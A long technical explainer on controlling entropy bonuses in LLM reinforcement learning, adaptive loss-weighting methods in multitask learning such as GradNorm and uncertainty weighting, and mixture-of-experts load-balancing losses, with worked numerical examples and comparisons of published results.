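*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives whether a single update raises or lowers entropy. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If an update makes the 70% token one percentage point more likely and the others lose probability in proportion, entropy falls by 0.015. If the update raises the 10% token by one point instead, entropy rises by 0.016. Since a policy mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, training on answers with a positive advantage usually lowers entropy, and training on answers with a negative advantage usually raises it.

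Entropy tends to fall by default under GRPO, even though advantages sum to zero within a group. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the model was consistently more confident in the answers with positive advantages, so those answers lowered entropy more than the answers with negative advantages raised it.

The strength of this downward pressure changes over a run. Wrong answers push entropy up, and they become scarcer as the model improves. But once every answer in a prompt's group is correct, the reward stops pushing entropy in either direction on that prompt. A fixed bonus keeps its weight throughout, so late in training it can be the only force still acting on entropy.

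### Why the coefficient is hard to set

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every token the same probability, because the entropy over n tokens equals ln n minus the divergence from that uniform policy. The bonus therefore pulls a language model toward random tokens, rather than toward fluent text as an ordinary KL penalty does, and the pull is stronger when there are more tokens to choose from.

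The closed-form optimum for KL penalties shows how much this matters. Suppose a policy makes one choice, and only one option earns a reward of 1. The table gives the probability of choosing that option under the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus.

| λ | 100 options | 100,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 97.7% | 4% |

Any of these coefficients works when the policy chooses among 100 options, as in many games, but with 100,000 options, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, a small change in λ determines whether the policy learns the task at all.

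Real coefficients are much smaller than 0.1, but any one token also changes the reward by much less than it does in the table, and only the ratio of the coefficient to that change matters. If a wrong token lowers the chance of a correct final answer by two percentage points, λ = 0.002 has the same effect as λ = 0.1 in the table (ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation). As a model learns to recover from bad steps, each token affects the reward less, so a fixed coefficient could have a stronger effect even before the reward saturates.

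*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) gives a bound on the error that an entropy bonus introduces. The bound grows with the number of possible answers and with the rarity of good ones. In a simulated task with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one or five were.

### Runs with a fixed coefficient

Shen trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset, using a fixed entropy coefficient of 0.002. Entropy was stable at first, but from around step 175 it fluctuated wildly, and the test score levelled off at about the same time. Another fixed-coefficient run that Shen describes became unstable after step 200, again as performance saturated.

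*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a different problem, in which the same entropy bonus coefficient had opposite effects on different training data. The entropy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell when it trained on maths alone, but exploded when it trained on both maths and code. Mistral dropped the bonus and instead adjusted Clip-Higher, DAPO's looser upper limit on updates, moving it between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy steady.

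In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and an entropy bonus. Entropy spiked after step 1,500.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a practitioner's account of training Qwen3-4B to answer questions with a search tool. Without an entropy bonus, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. A large bonus made entropy explode and the text incoherent, and a smaller one also failed. Verma concludes that a global bonus has "no stable setting" because the pressure toward collapse varies and a constant bonus can't adjust to it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two coefficients. The book also describes the smaller bonus's failure inconsistently, as a return of the collapse pressure in one table and as a slower explosion in another.

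Unstable entropy did surprisingly little to test scores. These are average single-attempt accuracies, with the best checkpoint of each run in Shen's case.

| Experiment | No bonus | Fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six benchmarks | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-distilled 1.5B model, six benchmarks | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, four benchmarks | 33.4% | 34.3% |
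| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base, three benchmarks | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The bonus neither ruined these models nor helped them much. An entropy spike is a reason to test a checkpoint, but it doesn't prove the model is worse.

### Whether saturation explains the instability

Shen's MATH run fits the takeover account best. With 512 problems per batch, one pass over the dataset takes about 15 steps, so by step 175 the model was on its twelfth pass. The reward gradient had probably faded on many problems by then, leaving little to counteract the bonus. But the run without a bonus also stopped improving at around the same step, with its entropy almost gone, so the bonus can't be the only cause of the plateau.

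The other runs fit the saturation explanation less well. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the training reward was still rising steadily when entropy spiked, which is hard to reconcile with a saturated objective. Their setup also included Clip-Higher, which has a large effect on entropy by itself. With no entropy bonus, entropy at step 2,000 was 0.34 with Clip-Higher and 0.03 without it.

Mistral's two runs used different data. Code and maths prompts can differ in how many continuations are reasonable, how often the model succeeds and how much each token affects the reward, and any of these differences would change the balance between the reward and a fixed bonus. Mistral's standard recipe discards zero-variance groups, so if the 3-billion-parameter runs used that recipe, the bonus never acted alone on a solved prompt.

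Entropy can explode even without a bonus. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, which has neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. With Clip-Higher, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, long before the score levelled off. Answers with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise, as Li and colleagues' analysis would predict. Reducing the upper clipping limit from 0.28 to 0.26 improved accuracy slightly but did not remove the later plateau.

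Wu and colleagues blame the group mean that GRPO and DAPO subtract from each reward. On a hard prompt, a few successes give every other answer a negative advantage. Their method subtracts a quantile instead, so that only the rare correct answers count on hard prompts and only the remaining failures count on easy ones.

Rerunning training with λ = 0 from a checkpoint saved before the entropy began to rise can separate these causes. If entropy stays level, the bonus was necessary for the explosion. If it still climbs, the clipping limit and the negative advantages are more likely causes. Plotting the share of all-correct groups with the entropy helps test for saturation.

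### A target in place of a coefficient

Instead of choosing λ, one can choose a level of entropy and let the program adjust λ to reach it. This device comes from soft actor-critic, an algorithm widely used in robotics. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that a good fixed coefficient is hard to find because the resulting entropy varies unpredictably between tasks, and also during training as the policy improves. The paper therefore treats entropy as a constraint:

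$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H \ge H_{\text{target}}$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to multiply the constraint by a variable λ, which cannot be negative, and add it to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(H - H_{\text{target}})$$

The policy maximizes this expression. Because $\lambda H_{\text{target}}$ doesn't depend on the policy, the policy is simply training with an ordinary entropy bonus of weight λ. Meanwhile λ moves so as to minimize the same expression, whose slope with respect to λ is $H - H_{\text{target}}$. A gradient step on λ is therefore

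$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda - \eta_\lambda\,(H - H_{\text{target}})\bigr)$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ sets how fast λ changes. If entropy is below the target, λ rises, and if entropy is above it, λ falls, to zero if necessary. The constraint applies to the average entropy, so the policy can be certain in some situations and undecided in others.

Shen uses a band instead of a single level. The coefficient stays put while entropy is inside the band, and outside it moves in proportion to the distance from the nearer edge. In the MATH experiment the band was 0.15 to 0.24, λ started at 0.002, and $\eta_\lambda$ was also 0.002. Suppose the measured entropy is 0.34, which is 0.10 above the band. Then

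$$\lambda \leftarrow 0.002 - 0.002 \times 0.10 = 0.0018$$

An entropy of 0.05, equally far below the band, would raise λ to 0.0022. Shen also keeps λ between 0.0006 and 0.009. If entropy stayed at 0.34, λ would reach its lower limit after seven updates. If entropy stayed at 0.05, λ would take 35 updates to reach the upper limit, so this controller can be slow to counter a collapse.

Shen's full method averaged 46.8% on the benchmarks where plain GRPO scored 45.0%. It adapts the coefficient, but it also leaves the least likely third of the vocabulary out of the entropy calculation. In a test that kept this narrower bonus and varied only the coefficient, fixed and adaptive versions reached similar scores. With the fixed coefficient, entropy and answer length rose sharply, and the answers repeated reasoning without becoming more accurate. The test therefore shows that adapting the coefficient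 makes answers shorter and more stable, while the accuracy gain may come from the narrower bonus.

An adaptive KL controller applies the same method to β. It raises β when the policy's divergence from its reference is above a chosen target and lowers β when the divergence is below it. It responds to a measurement at every update, unlike a preset schedule for β or a reference reset.

Lowering λ can only remove the bonus, so if clipping or negative advantages drive the explosion, as in Wu and colleagues' run, entropy can keep rising even with λ at zero. Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, can raise or lower entropy because it doesn't use a bonus. When entropy is below its target band, Entrocraft drops answers with positive advantages from the update, and when entropy is above the band, it drops those with negative advantages. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.5% with Entrocraft and 47.2% with plain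 GRPO.

Another option is to tie the entropy term to the main signal so that the two fade together. Cheng and colleagues add a term to each token's advantage that grows with the token's entropy but never exceeds half the size of the original advantage, so it is zero in all-correct groups. This doesn't preserve entropy, which ended at 0.17 compared with 0.34 for the baseline, but it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on all four benchmarks. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) keeps a true entropy bonus but applies it only to prompts where the model's accuracy is at or below a set level, so the bonus can't take over on solved prompts.

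### Choosing the target

Using an entropy target instead of a fixed coefficient still leaves a hard choice, but people can at least read entropy from a log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a conventional default for soft actor-critic, which is minus the number of action dimensions. That makes sense for continuous movements, whose entropy can be negative, but not for language models, which choose from a finite vocabulary and so never have entropy below zero.

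Targets also transfer poorly between language models. Shen used a target band of 0.15 to 0.24 for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.35 to 0.62 for another. Mistral found that a system prompt inviting its model to be "as casual and as long as you want" raised the model's entropy. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* therefore sets the target as a fraction of the entropy at the start of each run.

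An entropy target that works early in training can also stop working later. Li and colleagues held entropy at 0.5 and found that training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. Entropy swung widely and performance dropped. They attribute this to a shortage of wrong answers. Entrocraft raises entropy by training only on answers with negative advantages, and at a 99% success rate, a batch of 8,192 answers contains only about 82 wrong ones. When they gradually lowered the target band from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, training stayed stable and the model was still improving after 400,000 samples. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) also uses a target that falls during training.

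A bonus-based controller could have a related problem if its entropy target is higher than the policy can reach while still answering correctly. λ would then keep rising until the bonus outweighs the reward. Capping λ reduces the damage, and if λ stays at the cap for many steps, that is a sign that the target is too high.

Reaching the entropy target doesn't guarantee useful variety. In Wu and colleagues' DAPO run, the high-entropy tokens early in training included words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let", although entropy was high. Pass@16 on held-out problems is a better check of useful variety than entropy, because it rises only if the extra variety leads to correct answers the model would otherwise have missed.

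## Adaptive loss weighting in multitask learning

An entropy controller changes λ to keep entropy near a target. In multitask learning, one network learns several tasks at once, and adaptive weighting methods use the tasks' losses or gradients to change every task's weight during training. Some of these methods speed up takeover by the auxiliary losses when the main task finishes first, even though they look like an obvious remedy for it.

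The same example can illustrate most adaptive weighting methods. The main and auxiliary losses are squared losses with the same curvature, and both start at 1. The main loss has fallen to 0.01, but the auxiliary loss has fallen only to 0.5. The slope of a squared loss is proportional to the square root of the loss, so with equal fixed weights the auxiliary gradient is √50, or about 7, times as large as the main one and makes up 88% of their combined magnitude.

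### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, adjust the weights so that all tasks train at similar rates. At each step the program measures $G_i$, the norm of task i's weighted gradient, usually only in the last layer that the tasks share. It also works out what fraction of each task's initial loss remains, and divides that by the average fraction over all tasks to get $r_i$. The target for each gradient norm is

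$$G_i^{\text{target}} = \bar G\, r_i^{\,\alpha}$$

where $\bar G$ is the average norm and α is an exponent that the user chooses. The program then takes a gradient step on the weights to shrink the gaps between actual and target norms, treating the targets as constants. Finally, it rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

In the example, the average remaining fraction is 0.255, so r is 0.039 for the main task and 1.96 for the auxiliary one. Chen and colleagues got their best results on indoor scenes with α = 1.5. At that value, the main task's target is 0.8% of the average gradient, and the auxiliary task's is about 2.7 times the average. The auxiliary share rises from 88% to over 99%, so GradNorm speeds up the takeover. The method is designed to work this way. A task with 1% of its loss left is ahead of the others, so GradNorm gives the others more influence.

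A smaller exponent has the opposite effect. GradNorm sets a target ratio of $50^{\alpha}$ between the auxiliary and main gradients, while equal fixed weights on squared losses give $50^{0.5}$. For squared losses, GradNorm therefore protects the main task when α is below 0.5 and works against it when α is higher. For cross-entropy, the break-even point is near α = 1, because the slope is nearly proportional to the loss once the loss is small. At α = 0, GradNorm makes the two gradients equal.

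Lowering the loss weight of a task that the network has already learned can reduce that task's test error. Chen and colleagues trained a network to estimate depth, surface normals and room corners from photographs. The network learned depth fastest, and GradNorm cut the weight on depth below 0.10. The training loss for depth ended much higher than with equal weights, but its test error was about 5% lower. The researchers take this as a sign that GradNorm reduced overfitting.

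GradNorm also doesn't distinguish a slow task from one that has stopped learning. On a dataset of faces, the classifiers for glasses and head pose got stuck predicting the most common answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks. An auxiliary task with very noisy labels could gain weight in the same way, because much of its loss can't be eliminated. GradNorm can't be applied to a KL penalty if the policy starts as a copy of its reference, because the initial loss is zero and the fraction of it remaining is undefined.

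### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed uncertainty weighting in 2017. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the network learns a noise parameter $\sigma_i$ for each task along with its other parameters. For a squared loss $L_i$, the task contributes

$$\frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i$$

to the total. A noisy task gets a large σ and therefore a small weight, and the logarithm stops σ from growing forever.

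To see what this does to a fading task, set the slope with respect to σ to zero:

$$-\frac{L_i}{\sigma_i^3} + \frac{1}{\sigma_i} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma_i^2 = L_i$$

Substituting that value gives ½ + ½ ln $L_i$. With the best noise parameters, uncertainty weighting therefore minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses, as *Multi-Loss Weighting with Coefficient of Variations* (Groenendijk, Gevers and colleagues, 2020) also points out. The gradient of ln $L_i$ is ∇$L_i$/$L_i$, so each task's gradient is divided by its own loss.

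Minimizing the logarithm of the main loss divides its gradient by the loss itself, which keeps the gradient from vanishing as the main task saturates. For cross-entropy with a margin w, both the loss and its slope fall like e^(−w), so their ratio stays close to one however confident the model becomes. Against a fixed penalty of (λ/2)w² with λ = 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy stops at a margin of 3.36, while its logarithm would stop at about 100. In practice, standard 32-bit code rounds the loss to zero at a margin of about 16.6, so the program would divide by zero before getting that far.

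For a squared loss with error e, dividing the gradient by the loss gives 2e/e² = 2/e, which grows without limit as the error shrinks. At an error of 0.01, the gradient is 200 instead of 0.02. Any noise in the gradient is also multiplied by 10,000.

The sum of logarithms also has no lower bound, since the total goes to minus infinity as any one loss approaches zero. *Dynamic Restrained Uncertainty Weighting Loss for Multitask Learning of Vocal Expression* (2022) describes negative totals as a major disadvantage of the method and uses a revision by Liebel and Körner meant to keep the total positive. A negative total is harmless in itself, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its gradient, but it is a sign that some weights have become very large. The problem would be severe with a KL penalty in the sum, because a policy that never left its reference would have a penalty of exactly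 zero and therefore the lowest possible total.

Chen and colleagues observed that networks with uncertainty weighting trained quickly at first and then deteriorated. They attributed the deterioration to the growing weights, which raise the overall learning rate. Adam cancels a scaling factor shared by all the task losses, so their explanation fits plain gradient descent better.

*TRACE* (2026), a model of heart recordings, still uses uncertainty weighting to bring a reconstruction loss of 0.02 to 0.05 and a contrastive loss of 4 to 8 onto one scale. If the ratio between the two losses stayed constant, a fixed weight in the low hundreds on the reconstruction loss would also correct the difference. Adaptive weighting is worth using only if the ratio changes during training.

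### Computing the weights directly

In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned noise parameters with their optimal values, recomputed for each batch. Learned parameters can adjust very slowly; in one of their runs, the weights took about 100 of 400 epochs to recover from a poor starting value.

Dividing each loss by its current value removes the lag, but every weighted loss then equals one, so the logged total is constant and doesn't measure progress. The division also gives a batch that happens to be easy about as much influence on the update as one the model could learn more from.

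Their preferred version feeds the inverse losses into a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{1/(T L_i)}}{\sum_j e^{1/(T L_j)}}$$

The temperature T controls how even the weights are. No weight can exceed one, so the main gradient can't grow without bound as the main loss approaches zero. Here is the auxiliary task's share of the gradient in the example, first with the original losses and then with the two tasks' losses swapped.

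| Method | Main loss 0.01, auxiliary 0.5 | Main loss 0.5, auxiliary 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 88% | 12% |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| GradNorm, α = 1.5 | over 99% | under 1% |
| Uncertainty weighting, best σ | 12% | 88% |
| Softmax version, T = 20 | 5% | 95% |
| Softmax version, T = 100 | 73% | 27% |

None of these methods distinguishes the main task from the auxiliary one. Uncertainty weighting prevents the auxiliary task from taking over when the main task finishes first, but if the auxiliary task is easier, it gives that task most of the gradient while the main task still has half of its loss left to reduce. GradNorm with a high exponent favors the main task when the auxiliary task is easier, but lets the auxiliary task take over when the main task finishes first.

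Kirchdorfer and colleagues also found that uncertainty weighting overfits. On CelebA, a dataset with 40 yes-or-no questions about each face, it drove the training loss on most questions almost to zero. For baldness, its test loss was lowest at epoch 5 and then rose, while the softmax version reached a slightly lower test loss at epoch 31. Over all 40 questions, the average error was 9.26% with uncertainty weighting, 9.00% with equal weights and 8.95% with the softmax version. Keeping a task's gradient from shrinking after the model has learned the task can therefore make the model fit noise in the training set.

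### Weighting by variation

Groenendijk and colleagues hypothesize that a loss is satisfied once its variance has fallen toward zero. They divide each new loss value by the average of that loss's earlier values, which puts all losses on the same scale, and track the mean and standard deviation of this ratio. Each loss's weight is proportional to the ratio's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), and the weights add up to one.

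Under this rule, a saturated main task can get more or less weight than the auxiliary task. For example, if the auxiliary loss hovers around 0.5 and varies by 5%, a main loss that hovers around 0.002 and varies by 50% gets ten times the auxiliary weight. A main loss that has settled at a floor of 0.3 and varies by only 1% gets a fifth of the auxiliary weight. These ratios ignore the earlier history, but the actual method computes its statistics over the whole run, so the weights would take a long time to reflect either state.

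The loss of a stuck task is constant, like that of a task that has finished learning, so this method reduces the stuck task's weight, whereas GradNorm increases it. Neither method can be used to determine from the loss alone whether more training would help.

Unlike the other balancing methods, this one was designed for a single task with several losses, which is closer to a main objective with auxiliary terms. For depth estimation on street scenes, its average relative error was 0.199, compared with 0.211 for equal weights and 0.196 for hand-tuned weights, so it roughly matched manual tuning without requiring a manual search.

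### Using the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees

Du and colleagues built their method around a main task. The program computes the cosine between the main gradient $g_M$ and the auxiliary gradient $g_A$ in the shared parameters, and the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bigl(g_M + g_A \max(0, \cos(g_M, g_A))\bigr)$$

A simpler version, used in most experiments, adds the whole auxiliary gradient when the cosine is zero or positive and drops it otherwise. It needs only the sign of the cosine, which is easier to estimate from noisy batches than its exact value.

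"Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity" proves that gated training converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough. The gate drops the auxiliary gradient whenever it conflicts with the main-loss gradient $g_M$, so to first order each step lowers the main loss by at least $\eta\lVert g_M\rVert^2$. In the paper's one-parameter example, gated training would settle at the main optimum of 10, while training with a fixed auxiliary weight of λ = 0.1 stops at 9.09. The proof doesn't cover speed, and the paper gives a toy example in which gating slows training.

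The ImageNet experiment tests whether the gate blocks the auxiliary loss when it should. The main task was to recognize one class of image, and the auxiliary task was to recognize another. The cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons.

With close pairs, gating gave the same early boost as training on both tasks, and all methods ended at about the same accuracy. With distant pairs, training on both tasks did worse than training on the main task alone throughout the run. Gating prevented this harm only from about step 15,000, after which it caught up with single-task training. Du and colleagues attribute the delay partly to noise in the cosine. A saturated main task would make the cosine noisier, because the task's true gradient shrinks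 while much of the noise may remain. If the cosine becomes equally likely to be positive or negative, the gate lets through about half of the auxiliary steps at random.

In grid worlds where an agent had a teacher trained on slightly different rewards, gating was clearly better than a fixed weight. After 10,000 steps, the gated agents averaged 3 points, while agents that always followed both the teacher and the reward averaged about 1, and agents without a teacher averaged slightly more than 1. When the teacher was perfect, gating did worse than always following it, again because of noise. On the digits rotated by 135 degrees, gating removed only about a third of the harm caused by a fixed weight.

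Gating depends on the directions of the gradients but not their sizes. If the main gradient is (0.001, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (0.1, 1), the cosine is 0.1, so the simple version applies an auxiliary step a thousand times as long as the main one. It also applies auxiliary steps along directions where the main loss is flat, since the cosine there is zero. The weighted version scales the auxiliary gradient to a tenth of its size in the first case and to zero in the second.

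The gate can also block a helpful term. In the three-weight model that weight decay moves toward (1, 1, 1), the gradients of the main loss and the penalty point in opposing directions once the model has fitted its example, so the cosine is negative and the gate shuts. The weights would stay near (4, 0, −1), with a mean squared error of about 14 on new inputs, and the model would never generalize. Du and colleagues mention the general problem that a step that raises the main loss now may lead to better features later, though they did not see this problem in their experiments.

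### The case for fixed weights

Two papers from 2022 cast doubt on adaptive methods as a whole. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of them with a plain sum of the losses, which they trained with the usual protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. No adaptive method consistently beat the plain sum in image classification or reinforcement learning. They suggest that many of the methods work by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do. A plain sum needs one backward pass per step, while methods that use each task's gradient generally need one per task.

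In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the fixed weights. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off curve, along which one language could improve only if the other got worse. GradNorm and four other adaptive methods produced results on that curve but never beyond it. In most runs, these methods' weights barely changed during training.

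The adaptive methods also ran at less than half the speed. When Xin and colleagues used the extra compute to train a deeper model with fixed weights, results improved in both languages. They also warn that careless tuning can make one method falsely appear best, since searching only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed.

This evidence is strong for the problem studied, but it has little bearing on saturation. The French and Chinese datasets had 41 million and 26 million examples, and the models hardly overfitted, so neither task was close to saturation. The adaptive weights barely moved, as expected when no gradient fades much faster than another. Romanian, with only 0.6 million examples, came closest to an exception. A fixed split of about 30/70 gave the best test results for both languages at once, while the adaptive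 methods stayed near equal weights and generalized worse.

### Replies and later benchmarks

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, reply that the critics chose problems that were too easy. On street scenes with two tasks and seven object classes, they too found little difference between a plain sum of the losses and an adaptive method. The difference grew when they added a third task and raised the number of classes to 19. On QM9, where the task is to predict 11 properties of a molecule, a plain sum did 136% worse on average than separate models for each property, and the best adaptive method did 54% worse.

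The weights that an adaptive method had converged to were then frozen and used to train again. On QM9 the frozen weights did as well as the adaptive method, and on street scenes they came within half a point of it. The adaptive weights had stopped changing much late in training, which explains why freezing them made so little difference. Frozen weights were less reliable, though. With one set on QM9, the results ranged from 50% to 95% worse than separate models.

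In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) found that the best fixed weights gave the tasks gradients of similar size throughout training. Their method uses this pattern to choose weights during the first part of a run, then freezes them for the rest. The table combines their benchmarks with those of Kirchdorfer and colleagues. Each figure is the average gain over separate single-task models, and a dash marks a combination missing from the comparison.

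| Benchmark | Equal weights | Searched fixed weights | Uncertainty weighting | GradNorm | Softmax version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes (Yang) | −1.1% | +0.4% | −1.0% | −1.1% | – |
| Cityscapes, three tasks (Yang) | −10.6% | +1.4% | −5.7% | −12.1% | – |
| Cityscapes, SegNet (Kirchdorfer) | −59.9% | −1.9% | −9.0% | – | −4.4% |
| Cityscapes, ResNet-50 (Kirchdorfer) | −5.3% | −2.1% | −0.5% | – | −0.3% |
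| NYUv2, SegNet (Kirchdorfer) | −4.6% | +5.3% | +0.3% | – | +2.3% |
| NYUv2, ResNet-101 (Kirchdorfer) | +10.1% | +12.5% | +10.4% | – | +12.3% |

Searched weights gave the best results in five of the six rows, but finding them takes many training runs. Yang and colleagues report the best of 20 runs, and Kirchdorfer and colleagues count 108 runs for three tasks at three learning rates. A full search is impractical with 40 tasks, and none of the 50 random combinations they tried on CelebA beat equal weights. The choice of method mattered less in larger networks. On NYUv2, the gap between the best and worst methods was 13 points with SegNet and 3 with ResNet-101.

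GradNorm has performed poorly outside its original paper. *Robust Analysis of Multi-Task Learning Efficiency* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 methods on a robot-grasping dataset and left GradNorm out of those results because it did so badly. Training covered only the early stage, so GradNorm failed well before any late takeover by the auxiliary losses.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the optimizer. Elich and colleagues found that on Cityscapes with SegNet, uncertainty weighting performed best under Adam, while a method that alters gradient directions performed best under gradient descent with momentum. Results from 2026 are still mixed. The model trained in *TRINITY* (2026), a benchmark for picking highlights from videos, did best with equal weights, and doubling or halving one task's weight made no significant difference. *USCNet* (2026), which classifies kidney stones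 with help from a second task that outlines them in the image, did better with adaptive weights than with any of the fixed weights tested.

### Tasks as ends and tasks as means

Nearly all these comparisons average the results over every task, which is appropriate when each task matters for its own sake, as depth and object recognition do for a self-driving car. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines auxiliary learning as the special case in which one task matters and the others exist to support it. In that case, a method can improve the average and still be a bad choice for the main task. Gama and Grassi state that they did not test this case.

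The theory of Milanesio and colleagues shows how far the two goals can diverge. If two tasks are equally noisy and have gradients of the same size, GradNorm would give both a weight of 1. At that weight, Milanesio and colleagues' formula predicts no benefit from the auxiliary task. The best weight is 0.41 in the linear case, and it was usually no higher in the nonlinear networks they simulated. They also find that an auxiliary task should get more weight when its labels are less noisy than the main task's, and in that case uncertainty weighting does adjust the weight in the right direction.

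*Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression* (2026) derives the conditions under which auxiliary tasks help a main task in linear models. They help more when their best solutions are close to the main task's and their labels are less noisy. Depending on the tasks, they can also do harm if their total weight exceeds a limit. The benefit shrinks when the shared training examples are plentiful. None of these conditions depends on how much of its loss the auxiliary task has left, which GradNorm measures.

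Balancing also prevents the user from controlling a loss's influence through λ. Elich and colleagues prove that uncertainty weighting with the best σ is unaffected by the scale of a loss. The loss then enters the objective as a logarithm, and since ln(λA) = ln λ + ln A, λ only adds a constant, which has no gradient. λ also cancels in GradNorm, because the fraction of the initial loss that remains doesn't depend on scale, and the adaptive weight offsets any change in the gradient's size. If a user sets λ = 0.01 to give a term little influence, both methods undo that choice, much as normalizing rewards separately does when no weights are applied afterward.

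When a model has several tasks that matter and an auxiliary term, the balancing method should cover only the tasks that matter, with the auxiliary term added afterward at a λ chosen by its effect on those tasks' validation scores. If the balancing weights hardly change over a trial run, you can freeze them to save the extra backward passes. If one weight keeps climbing as another task's loss approaches zero, the method is responding to saturation, and you should check whether the task gaining weight still improves on held-out data.

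Of these methods, gating suits the auxiliary term best, provided the term's benefit shows up in the current main gradient, as it does with a teacher that is right only some of the time. Averaging the cosine over many batches makes the gate less erratic once the main gradient is small. Gating is a poor choice for weight decay and for tie-breakers such as a small length penalty, which are meant to choose between solutions with the same main loss.

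## Lowering or removing auxiliary terms on a schedule

A developer can decide before the run when an auxiliary term's weight will fall and by how much, instead of adapting it during training. The clearest published examples come from pretraining large language models. Late in training, developers have reduced the correction that spreads tokens evenly across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and the weight on a loss for predicting more than one token ahead.

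### The load-balancing loss

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the subnetworks, called experts, for every token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Without correction, routers tend to favour the same few experts. Those experts train on more data, improve and receive still more tokens, while the others learn little.

Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, give the standard load-balancing loss as

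$$A = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where N is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for that expert. If four experts share the work equally, A is 1. If one expert gets everything, A is 4.

Token counts have no gradient, so training treats $f_i$ as a constant and the loss acts only through $P_i$. For a single token with router probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the slope with respect to expert j's score is

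$$N p_j \Bigl(f_j - \sum_i f_i p_i\Bigr)$$

Suppose four experts handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens, and for one token the router gives the first expert a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. The slope for the first expert is 4 × 0.7 × (0.40 − 0.34) = 0.17, so training lowers its score. The formula doesn't depend on how well that expert predicts the next token, so the loss can interfere with language modelling by pushing a token away from the expert that suits it best.

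When the load is even, the loss still has a value of 1, but its slope is zero for every token, so unlike weight decay, it stops affecting the weights. In practice it never switches off completely, because loads vary between batches. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that with small batches, such losses push the router to balance every batch, when only the balance over the whole dataset matters. A batch of mostly code would then have to use experts that specialize in something else.

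A coefficient of 0.001 is common. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) both use it. But the effect of a coefficient depends on how the loss is defined. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) doesn't divide the token counts by the number of experts each token uses. With eight experts per token, a balanced layer then has a loss of 8 instead of 1, and the same coefficient has eight times the effect.

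Within the usual range, the coefficient seems to matter little. Li and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.0001, each with and without the bias correction described below, in models with 50 million active parameters. With up to 512 experts, every combination performed about equally well except 0.01 with the correction. Much larger values do cause harm, as in the run with the coefficient raised to 0.8. Neither experiment lowered the coefficient late in training.

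### Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

Loss-free balancing gives each expert a bias $b_i$. The router adds it to the expert's score when selecting experts, but the layer ignores it when weighting their outputs. After each step, the program updates

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{N} - f_i\right)$$

so an overused expert's bias falls by u and an underused expert's bias rises by u. There is no gradient, so gradient share can't measure the correction's influence, just as it can't for decoupled weight decay.

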